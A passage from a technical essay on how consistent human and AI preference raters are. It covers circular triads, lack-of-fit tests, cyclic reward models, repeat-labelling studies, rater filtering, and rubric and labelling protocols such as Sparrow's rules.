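Longer lists of answers also inflate the coefficient. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, with equally spaced scores, the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of answers, n, while the maximum grows in proportion to n³. The coefficient therefore approaches 1, although the rater is still wrong about neighbours 27% of the time. Real judgements may not follow this pattern. When three language models compared homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, the share of circular triads stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. Either way, a developer who wants to compare two raters by their coefficients should give them the same answers to compare.

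Pokharel and colleagues also separate consistency within one round of judgements from stability between rounds. Both are worth checking, because a judge can have one without the other. A judge who picks a random order each morning and follows it all day never produces a cycle, but Tuesday's labels agree with Monday's only by chance. Another judge might give the same circular answers every day and so pass every repeat. Similarly, of the three language models, the one with the most stable rankings between rounds had the lowest coefficient on three of the four datasets.

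### Why one pair per prompt is not enough

Many preference datasets contain only two answers per prompt. A cycle needs at least three, so even a rater who labels these pairs at random will never produce one. A chain of comparisons can't produce a cycle either. If a rater compares only A with B, B with C, and C with D, some set of scores will fit any choices the rater makes.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) includes a theorem about this, in which each answer is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. If the lines form a tree, meaning that they contain no closed loop, the test statistic is exactly zero, so the test can't detect any lack of fit.

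A developer with one labelled pair for a prompt has to generate a third answer and buy two more labels to close a triad, which triples the labelling cost of that prompt. If the rater has already compared A with B and B with C, only the comparison of A with C is missing. In a full comparison of n answers, n − 1 labels are needed to connect the answers, and the other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 test whether the choices are consistent. Five answers take ten labels, six of which test consistency.

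Choosing pairs at random can leave most triads incomplete, so they can't be checked for cycles. If a developer includes each pair with probability p, all three pairs of a triad are present with probability p³. Thirty answers form 435 pairs and 4,060 triads, and a random 40% of the pairs completes about 260 triads. Pokharel and colleagues show that the share of these that are circular is still an unbiased estimate of the share among all triads, so a large random sample can work. With five answers, sampling pairs at the same rate gives, on average, four labels and fewer than one complete triad. For short lists, the developer should choose pairs that complete triads.

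Asking the rater to rank all the answers would be quicker, but a ranking can't contain a cycle. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, say an advantage of paired choices is that they can reveal cycles a direct ranking would hide.

Ties complicate the count. Many studies require a choice even when the rater sees no difference, and they commonly tell the rater to choose at random in that case. A careful rater who finds three answers equally good and follows this instruction will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Allowing ties instead makes new contradictions possible. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) lists two. The rater may prefer A to B and B to C but call A and C equal, or may call A equal to B and B equal to C but prefer A to C.

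The maximum number of inconsistent triads also rises, from two to four when there are four answers, so the original formula for ζ no longer applies. These triads are not always signs of carelessness. A rater may be unable to tell A from B or B from C and still notice that A is better than C, because two small differences add up to a visible one.

### Testing whether any scores fit

Counting cycles ignores how strongly a rater prefers one answer, although that strength can reveal problems that the plain choices hide.

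Suppose a rater says that A is better than B by 2 points, B is better than C by 2, and A is better than C by only 1. The choices are transitive, so T is zero. Yet no scores can produce these differences, since A should lead C by 4. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split such judgements into a linear part, which scores can explain, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, where consistent scores would give 0. Dividing the 3 equally among the three comparisons gives the split:

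| Comparison | Rater's judgement | Linear part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The linear part corresponds to scores of 1, 0 and −1. A cycle would appear only if the cyclic part exceeded 2, because the rater would then prefer C to A. Judgements can therefore conflict with every possible set of scores well before the choices form a circular triad.

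Singh and Davidov's lack-of-fit test measures the cyclic part directly. It finds the scores that best match all the judgements, then takes the difference between the average judgement on each pair and the gap those scores predict. It squares these differences, weights each by the number of comparisons of that pair, and adds them up. If the total is larger than random error would plausibly produce, no set of scores fits the judgements.

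One simulation had 30 items, ten comparisons of every pair, and a planted cyclic pattern made of two circular triads. The paper's test detected the pattern 82% of the time. The Kendall–Smith test, which takes the majority choice on each pair and counts circular triads, detected it 7.8% of the time, little more than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. Part of the difference comes from using strengths instead of plain choices, since a version of the Kendall–Smith test that also used strengths reached 50%. The rest comes from combining all the comparisons instead of checking triads one by one.

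These results don't carry over directly to ordinary preference labels. The simulation used 4,350 graded comparisons, far more than one rater would make on a single prompt. With only one judgement per pair, the test can't separate a cyclic pattern from random error unless the developer already knows the size of the error or which answers to suspect. Singh and Davidov propose a version for plain choices, based on the Bradley–Terry model, and report that early trials went well. They say it doesn't fully account for the two-valued data and leave a better test as an open problem.

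They also applied the test to nine seasons of professional basketball, treating the margin between two teams as a judgement of how much better one was. In every season, the test rejected a single ranking of the teams, even though no games were mislabelled. A team's style of play can suit it against one opponent and not another, and answers to a prompt may relate to one another in the same way.

### Cycles without mistakes

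Consider three answers to the question about boiling an egg, ranked on three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose a rater cares equally about accuracy, brevity and clarity, and picks whichever answer is better on more of them. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. These choices form a cycle even though the rater read every word and applied the same rule each time. The rater would give the same labels if asked again.

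The developer may still not want to accept the cycle, because the rule counts how many qualities favour an answer, not how strongly they favour it. If A contains a dangerous error in cooking time and C is only a little longer, most people would want accuracy to decide. A rubric that gives points for each quality and adds them up can't produce a cycle, because every answer receives a total. To write such a rubric, someone has to decide how much each quality is worth.

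The same table describes three raters who each care about a single quality. Each rater's preferences are transitive, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century.

Pooling labels from different raters before counting cycles can make consistent raters look inconsistent. Suppose three raters rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority choices form a cycle. If each pair goes to one of these raters at random, the labels match the majority on all three pairs with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the minority on all three with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. Both outcomes are cycles, so on average a third of the triads are circular, compared with a quarter for coin flips, even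 though no rater has made an error. To check raters, the developer has to give all three pairs of a triad to the same person and count cycles separately for each person.

Pooled labels can still show whether one ranking describes a group. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If their choices come from a single set of scores with independent random error, they should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measure how far choices fall short of this. Most of their data comes from language models, but they also analysed people's answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a runaway car should spare. The human answers fit a mixture equivalent to about 2.6 equally common orderings. Such a mixture can't show whether different people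 held different orderings or individuals switched between them.

A developer can separate genuine cycles from slips by combining the two checks and repeating every pair in a circular triad. Maas and colleagues developed such a method while studying treatment choices for cancer of the larynx. They asked about each pair an odd number of times and gave priority to choices that never changed. If each choice has an 80% chance of being correct, three identical choices in a row are 64 times as likely to be right as wrong, and five are 1,024 times as likely.

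The effect on cycles is large. With ε = 0.2, slips produce a cycle on 16% of triads when the rater judges each pair once. For slips to produce a cycle that stays the same through three rounds, the rater has to make the same mistake every time on one pair and no mistakes on the others, or an even less likely combination. The probability is

0.008 × 0.512² + 0.008² × 0.512 ≈ 0.002

where 0.008 is 0.2³ and 0.512 is 0.8³. A stable cycle is therefore probably a real feature of how the rater judges. When the method of Maas and colleagues meets one, it stops and recommends looking at the data again instead of forcing an order on it. Algorithms that simply remove cycles would overwrite this rater's judgement along with other people's slips.

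Three rounds require nine labels per triad, so it makes sense to start them only after a cycle appears. Memory can spoil this check too, because a rater who remembers a mistaken choice and repeats it will make an accidental cycle look genuine.

### What a single score loses

A reward model's scores can't reproduce a cycle of either kind. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) describe a case where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. A two-thirds preference requires a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. The three gaps would have to add up to 2.08, but differences between fixed scores around a cycle always add up to zero.

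If the developer collects equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, the best fit gives the three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The average loss per label is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true shares. Equal scores are an acceptable summary here, since no answer is best overall.

The result is much worse if the developer never asks about C and A. The two observed pairs form a chain, so the scores fit them exactly, and A leads C by 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. The reward model predicts that people will choose A over C 80% of the time, when they actually choose C 67% of the time. With β = 1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the formula for the ideal policy makes A four times as likely as C. The developer can't detect the error from the training loss, because the loss measures only the fit to the observed pairs.

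Dong and colleagues also show that cycles can add more to a reward model's loss when the model distinguishes more finely between answers. They divide the model's excess loss into a part caused by treating different answers as identical and a part caused by preferences that no scores can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they expose disagreements that a cruder model would average away. In their experiments, which included people's ratings of jokes and sushi, total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

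One alternative is to score pairs of answers instead of single answers. The General Preference Model, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, take as their starting point, represents each answer as a vector, or list of numbers, and calculates

s(A, B) = v_Aᵀ W v_B

The probability of preferring A is σ(s(A, B)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The matrix W is chosen so that swapping the two answers changes only the sign of s. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle and s is the sine of the angle from A to B. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, s is 0.87 for each step round the circle, so the model predicts that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

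Ordinary scores can easily represent an answer that is better than all the others, but this model has difficulty when the others form a cycle. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than A, B and C. The vectors for A, B and C add up to zero, so D's scores against them must also sum to zero and can't all be positive. Adding dimensions solves the problem in this example, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, the problem still occurs for some cycle.

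Their own Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward r to the circular part:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + v_Aᵀ W v_B

D now gets a high reward and beats the other three, which can still beat one another in a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a set of test questions for reward models, the hybrid scored higher than both the Bradley–Terry model and the General Preference Model, with a gain of 1.23% when all were built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it.

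The gain is modest, and it may not come from the circular part capturing genuine cycles in human judgement, because a more flexible model can improve for other reasons. The extra flexibility also lets the model fit cycles that came from raters' slips. Training the policy is more complicated too, because there is no longer a single number to maximise. Huang and colleagues treat training as a game between policies and look for one that no other policy beats more than half the time. If A, B and C were the only possible answers, and the three preferences in the cycle were equally strong, that policy would give each answer a third of the time.

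## How consistent raters are when studied

The calculations so far took a rater's error rate as given. Few researchers have measured it by showing raters the same pair of AI answers again. Most evidence on consistency comes from scores on a 100-point scale, or from comparing one rater with another.

### The same pair three days later

The study whose task most resembles ordinary preference labeling is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, only one answer drew on a profile of the participant. Participants used a five-step scale that ran from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their first choices.

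| First preference | Same answer preferred again | Repeat agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

The last column assumes that each person has a fixed preference and reverses each label independently with the same probability.

With 75 comparisons, the true repeat agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which corresponds to an error rate from 31% down to 13%. The range should be even wider because only ten people made the comparisons. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it could easily have arisen by chance in samples this small.

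In some ways the study made consistency easy. People judged answers to questions they had really asked, so they didn't have to imagine what a user might want, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. But anyone who switched to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Ties made up 18% of the judgements that the researchers kept from the main study. If the same share of repeats were ties, and those people had instead been forced to pick and did so at random, repeat agreement would have been about 77% and the error rate about 13%. Some people may also have changed their answer because they wanted something different three days later, not because they had made a slip or had no opinion.

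The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs where the first preference was strong. They discarded weak labels, not unreliable people.

People can be quite consistent when they follow written rules to choose between two items. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters compared two lists of causes and effects extracted from a text. They followed written guidelines, such as preferring names close to the text's own wording. When they repeated a comparison, they made the same choice 90.5% of the time, which implies an error rate of 5%. There may have been very few repeats, since 19 matches out of 21 would give 90.5%. The task was also narrower than judging a chatbot's answer. No group worked without guidelines, so it is unclear how much the guidelines helped.

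### Scores for the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues also searched two public datasets for people who had scored the same or similar items more than once. In PRISM, people scored a chatbot's answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They used a language model that measures sentence similarity to find pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts.

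By this standard, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%), though neither figure is an error rate.

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is meant to be worse. For example, one prompt describes children tormenting a cat, and its partner asks for the injuries in detail. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 gaps ran in the direction Ghafouri and colleagues expected, so those raters had noticed a real difference and scored it.

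The PRISM figure has a similar problem. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the two answers weren't identical, so the rater may have scored them differently because one was better liked. The count is also doubtful, because an appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The paper also reports an average gap of 23.7 points over all the candidate pairs. If that average applied to the 683 pairs, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by almost 59 points on average.

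The firmest PRISM evidence is a set of 44 cases in which one person scored exactly the same prompt and answer from the same model on different occasions. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by probable cause:

- In 25 cases they concluded that the rater had no real opinion, which they call a non-attitude. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
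- In 14 cases the rater seemed to build a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another.
- In four cases the rater seemed confused or inattentive. A model that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1.
- In one case, about a political statement, the rater seemed to hold a real but unsettled view.

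The 44 cases were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so they can't show how often people score an identical answer consistently. The sorting also depended on what the researchers thought a person could have an opinion about. The researchers classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which is close to true by definition because they had judged that nobody could hold a real preference about such exchanges. They acknowledge that they couldn't observe what raters were thinking.

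A rater's scores can also change while their preferences stay the same. Someone who gives a friendly greeting 50 on Monday and 100 on Thursday might prefer it to a rude one on both days. A scale adds a source of error because the rater has to decide each time what 50 means.

PluriHarms has three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues treat as equivalent, and these are more informative than the overall count.

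| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first version | Average harm score, second version | Raters who moved by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

The first two rows have about the same share of large swings, but the errors differ. On the app prompts, individual raters moved up and down while the averages barely changed, so a developer could fix the problem by asking more people. On the reactor prompts, the wording moved the whole group by 15 points, and asking more people would only measure that shift more precisely. One rater gave the first version 100 and the second 0.

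### Cycle rates exist for AI judges, not for people

No published study appears to have measured how often individual people produce cycles when they compare AI answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions that the field lacks a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The existing rates are for AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports that 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements broke transitivity, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

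Jahan and colleagues had 1.3 million human choices between long answers, but most of those choices could never form a cycle, which may explain why they don't report how often human choices do. The largest source is Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has more votes. Vote totals put all the comments in a single order, so labels made from them can't contradict one another.

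If people reverse 20% of labels, as the memory study implies, about 16% of their triads should be circular, which is close to the rate for Gemini 2.5. If they reverse 13%, the figure would be 11%. Nobody has tested either prediction.

The AI figures also depend heavily on the method. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* found a cycle rate of only 2.0% for GPT-4o when it averaged the model's judgements on a five-point scale. In the same paper, models that reasoned before comparing two answers were more accurate but produced more cycles, so a low cycle rate doesn't guarantee good labels. *ELSPR* (2025) suggests that AI judges produce cycles when answers are almost equally good, or when each answer is best at something different.

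Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found a cyclic pattern larger than sampling error would produce in pooled votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The pattern is between models and combines votes from many people on many prompts, so it doesn't show that any one voter was inconsistent. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, splits five answers to a prompt into five overlapping groups of three and sends the groups to different raters. When the combined results contain a cycle, an algorithm gives the answers involved the same rank, which may hide a rater's mistake or a difference of taste.

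*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) goes further and assumes that individuals never have cyclic preferences. This simplifies the mathematics of group cycles, but nobody has measured cycles in individuals' preferences.

Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) came close to collecting the data needed to check whether raters contradict themselves. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. For each of 20 prompts, the study arranged six answers in a ring and paired each with its two neighbours. Raters can contradict themselves on a ring only by preferring each answer to the next all the way round. Someone who flipped a coin for every pair would do so about 3% of the time, so the design would miss almost all carelessness. Adding the three pairs that join every second answer would have created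 a complete triad.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposed a measure of a rater's self-consistency in 2020. It applies the kappa formula to the rater's share of transitive triads, taking 75% as the share expected by chance when ties aren't allowed. A rater with 16% circular triads would score (0.84 − 0.75) / 0.25, or 0.36. The paper illustrated the method only with invented labels. It also warned that the measure suits broad criteria less well. Many preference labels record overall quality, which is a very broad criterion.

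### When scores and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of asking people to judge answers. People scored single answers from 1 to 7 and also chose between pairs, with "equal" as an option. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model that is now long out of date. Bansal and colleagues converted the scores into choices, so that an answer scored 5 beat one scored 4, and found that these disagreed with the direct choices on 59% of 500 comparisons.

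Most of the 59% disagreement involves ties rather than opposite preferences. In 45% of comparisons, one method resulted in a tie and the other in a winner. The two methods resulted in opposite winners in 14%. Many of the ties occurred because raters gave the top score of 7 to a large share of the answers. Two answers with a 7 count as equal even if the rater would prefer one of them side by side.

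Even so, scores and choices favored opposite responses in a third of the comparisons where both produced a winner. Some of these reversals probably reflect disagreement between people, because Bansal and colleagues gathered the two sets of labels independently. In a separate check, they compared one rater's choices with the majority of three others, gave half credit when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scores and choices agree 63% of the time by the same rule, so switching from scores to choices changed labels about as much as switching raters did.

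Whether people judged by choosing or scoring also affected which model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on choices made by GPT-3.5 and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. A developer who tests a model with the same type of feedback used to train it may overstate the improvement.

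Ties also accounted for most disagreements in the 2026 study by Casu and colleagues. When two raters disagreed, 63% of the time one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Disagreeing over whether there is a tie is less harmful than picking opposite winners, because a developer can leave ties out of training. Forcing raters to choose removes that option and turns some ties into random labels.

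### Why raters pick different winners

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagree about the same pair of answers. They used the datasets MultiPref, in which four raters compared each pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

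Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and recorded what the raters might have disagreed about. A pair could have several causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
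| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Disputes over refusals were also common in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference, not mistakes by raters.

The table is good evidence that people could reasonably disagree about these pairs, but weaker evidence that they actually disagreed for those reasons. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and answers. Their list has no category for rater mistakes, since "errors" means errors in the AI's answer. If one answer was long and the other short, and a rater clicked the wrong button or was unsure and defaulted to the longer one, the pair would probably be listed under length.

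A divergence rate of 39% does not rule out carelessness either. Suppose four raters would all prefer the same answer if they read carefully, but each reverses 12% of their labels at random. Ignoring ties, at least one would disagree with the others on about 40% of pairs. The repeat evidence is consistent with an error rate at least as high as 12%.

Raters surely differ in taste. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. It's hard to call either side wrong. But to learn how many of the 39% are cases like this, someone would have to ask the same raters again.

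### Does filtering remove noise or people's views?

Developers already use this kind of evidence to exclude data. Casu and colleagues left out one of their six raters, who agreed less with the other five (0.49) than those five agreed with one another (0.56). This made little difference, since the same AI judge came first with or without the sixth rater. The public version of HelpSteer2 omits pairs on which raters disagreed strongly. Both exclusions are based on the assumption that disagreement is a sign of bad data. If Zhang and colleagues are right, such exclusions also remove people with minority tastes and questions on which tastes differ.

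Ghafouri and colleagues filtered raters by how inconsistent each rater's own scores were, which seems fairer to minorities. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes.

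The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and a rater's average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, and report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the decision on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency, so averaging over more raters won't remove the bias.

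The link with leniency may also arise because the prompts in a theme differ from one another. Suppose a theme has five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a question about warning signs to a request for methods. One rater scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and another scores all five at 95. If their scores elsewhere vary equally, the first rater gets the higher ratio and counts as less consistent, even though this rater only distinguished between the prompts. The second rater is also harsher, so consistency could correlate with harshness even if no rater was careless.

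The 18.6% needs similar caution because the filter removed half the raters, not just a few outliers. In the appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Some prompts are so close to the threshold that any change of panel can change the verdict. Testing a random half of the raters would have shown how many, but the simulation didn't do this.

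In their statistical model of the inconsistency ratio, differences between raters accounted for about 11% of the variation that personal traits did not explain, and differences between themes accounted for about half. This weakens the case for dismissing raters at all, since a developer might gain more by rewriting or dropping certain questions.

Xing's theory explains why the labels alone can't settle the dispute. In that model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

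η + β(v_A − v_B)

where v_A and v_B are the values that careful raters would give the answers, β is how much attention raters pay to the difference, and η is a default, such as a liking for neat formatting. Suppose that 60% of people choose A, which is a log-odds of 0.41. A might be better by 0.41, with attention at 1 and no default. Or A might be worse by 1, with attention at 0.5 and a default of 0.91 in its favour. More votes of the same kind would never distinguish these cases. Xing proves that suitable defaults can reconcile any set of values with the observed votes.

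Filtering out inconsistent raters can remove the better ones. For example, if the better-looking of two answers about a medicine contains a wrong dose, a rater who never checks doses will choose it every time. A rater who checks only on some days will contradict themselves, but will be right whenever they check. A filter based on repeat agreement would keep the first rater and drop the second.

The most useful missing data would come from having raters relabel the items on which they disagreed with the majority. Suppose that a rater reverses 20% of labels by accident. On the second pass, the rater should dissent again on about 20% of the items where the first dissent was a slip and 80% of those where it was a settled view. Out of 20 dissents, the rater should therefore repeat about 4 if all were slips and about 16 if all were settled views. If the rater repeats 12, roughly two thirds were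 settled views. The developer can then keep the repeated dissents without judging the rater as a whole.

This test would not detect fixed habits either, so a developer would still need golden questions, such as pairs in which the longer answer contains only padding. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. A different test for hidden flaws is to point out the wrong dose and ask the raters again. If a divided vote becomes one-sided, the raters had missed something, but if it stays divided, they probably disagree about what matters. Xing suggests that response times and eye movements can also help, and illustrates this with data from a perceptual task.

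None of these studies combined repeated judgements from each rater with several raters for each pair. Zhang and colleagues had several raters for each pair but relied on a single judgement from each. The memory study repeated its questions, but each person judged answers to their own queries, so there was no majority to compare their judgements with. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

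Cost is unlikely to stop developers from repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label job would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. With five raters, that is 100 repeats each, about the number needed, by the earlier calculation, to detect someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs. Their suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater is too low for this. With 20 repeats and two misses allowed, a developer would pass 45% of such guessers and fail 8% of attentive raters.

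## How rater questions and rubrics are written in practice

A rater can give the same label every time and still be answering a different question from the one the developer intended. Developers try to prevent this through the form of the question and its written guidance.

### Five ways to ask about a boiled egg

In the earlier example about a soft-boiled egg, answer A says six minutes from the boil, then cold water. Answer B gives the same time near the end of four paragraphs on egg size, altitude and freshness. A developer can ask a rater about these answers in at least five ways.

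| Question | What the rater decides | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better overall? | Which qualities matter and how to weigh them | Scores that shift because the rater forgets what a 7 meant |
| Is one answer much better, slightly better, or are they about the same? | The same, plus the size of the difference | A guess that looks like a firm preference |
| How accurate, clear and concise is each answer, from 0 to 5? | How each answer does on each quality | One noticeable quality, such as length, that colours the whole judgement |
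| Does the answer claim that the AI has eaten an egg? | Whether the answer breaks one rule | A violation that the rater overlooks in an otherwise good answer |
| Does the answer say when to start timing? (one of several criteria written for this prompt) | Whether the answer meets each criterion | Mistakes by raters who don't know the subject or who expect different things |

A rater asked for an overall choice decides whether altitude is useful detail or padding, whereas the writer of a rubric for this one prompt decides that in advance. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for a correct time, 3 for saying when to start timing, 2 for the cold water and 2 for adjusting the time to the egg, and subtracts 2 for padding. A gets 10 points, missing only the 2 for adjustment. B gets 5 if it omits the starting point and the cold water, because the penalty for padding cancels its points for adjustment.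 If the writer had given 8 points for adjustment and no penalty for padding, B would win by 13 to 10, however carefully the rater worked.

Writing a rubric for every prompt is expensive, so developers often use one general rubric. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well each kind reproduces experts' choices between two research reports. When an AI judge scored the reports on a general rubric written by people, it picked the experts' favourite 48.8% of the time, which is about chance. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each prompt raised this to 60.8%, and rubrics from a model trained on the experts' choices raised it to 65.7%. The reports were hard to tell apart with the general rubric because the researchers had kept only the two best for each prompt, and both probably met its criteria.

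A specific rubric can still weight its criteria oddly. The trained model wrote one with thirteen criteria for a report on common network failures. This rubric awards 5 points for clear structure but deducts only 2 for incorrect technical explanations, so a well-organised report with wrong advice could outscore a correct one that is badly organised.

### Sparrow's rules

Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built, is an early example of the yes-or-no approach. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Each rule had to make sense by itself, because raters saw a different one for each conversation. The rater read the rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether Sparrow had.

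The researchers identified possible harms from published work and consulted a lawyer about legal, financial and medical advice. Some rules needed exceptions. For instance, the ban on financial advice allowed answers to general questions about investment. Other rules covered falsehoods that raters might otherwise miss or accept, such as a claim to have a body.

In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies. Glaese and colleagues trained different reward models on the two kinds of label, so raters didn't have to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a threat. The developers made that trade-off when they combined the scores in training. Raters also saw the web excerpt a factual reply was based on next to the reply, so they didn't have to look it up.

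Even after a tutorial and comprehension checks, raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Some rules were ambiguous, and some raters lacked the knowledge to apply them. The rater who tried to make Sparrow break a rule also judged whether it had, and may have been inclined to count a borderline reply as a success. These raters judged that Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of their conversations. The figure would be more convincing if a second rater who hadn't taken part had also judged them.

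### Sixteen experts and 5,651 pairs of reports

Lv and colleagues describe one of the most detailed recent protocols for an overall choice. Their 16 raters all had at least a master's degree, and at least three judged each pair of reports. The raters didn't know which AI system had written each report, and the software shuffled which report appeared on which side.

Under the guidelines, raters first noted what the prompt asked for, then read both reports in full, compared them side by side, and only then chose. This order was meant to stop them from deciding after a few paragraphs. The researchers expected each pair to take 10 to 15 minutes and flagged any that took under three. They also warned raters against rewarding length, heavy formatting or the number of citations.

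Raters compared the reports on four qualities: alignment with the request, usefulness, completeness and coherence. The researchers set no weights because they wanted to learn how people trade these qualities off. But they told raters to prioritize the qualities in the order listed whenever different qualities favored different reports. Those are the cases that reveal trade-offs, so raters who followed the instruction recorded the researchers' priorities instead of their own.

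Raters could not call a tie, because in pilot studies that option had made the borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data. Instead, the researchers forced a choice and let the majority decide. If there was no majority after a fourth rater, they discarded the pair.

The protocol has three further safeguards:

- **Calibration.** Before starting, each rater judged 20 practice pairs that the researchers had labelled after discussion, and had to match at least 16. A coin-tosser would pass 0.6% of the time. Someone who matches the researchers' labels 70% of the time in the long run would pass 24% of the time, and someone at 90% would pass 96% of the time. The test keeps out guessers but lets in a fair number of mediocre raters.
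- **A required reason.** Raters explained each choice in one to three sentences, which the researchers used for auditing and not for training. A reason that names a missing part of the answer is easy to check. One that says "more complete" may only mean that the rater liked the longer report.
- **A confidence flag.** Raters could mark their confidence as low, medium or high, and the lead rater audited every low-confidence pair. The flag keeps a doubtful choice but makes it visible. It won't catch a rater who is confidently wrong.

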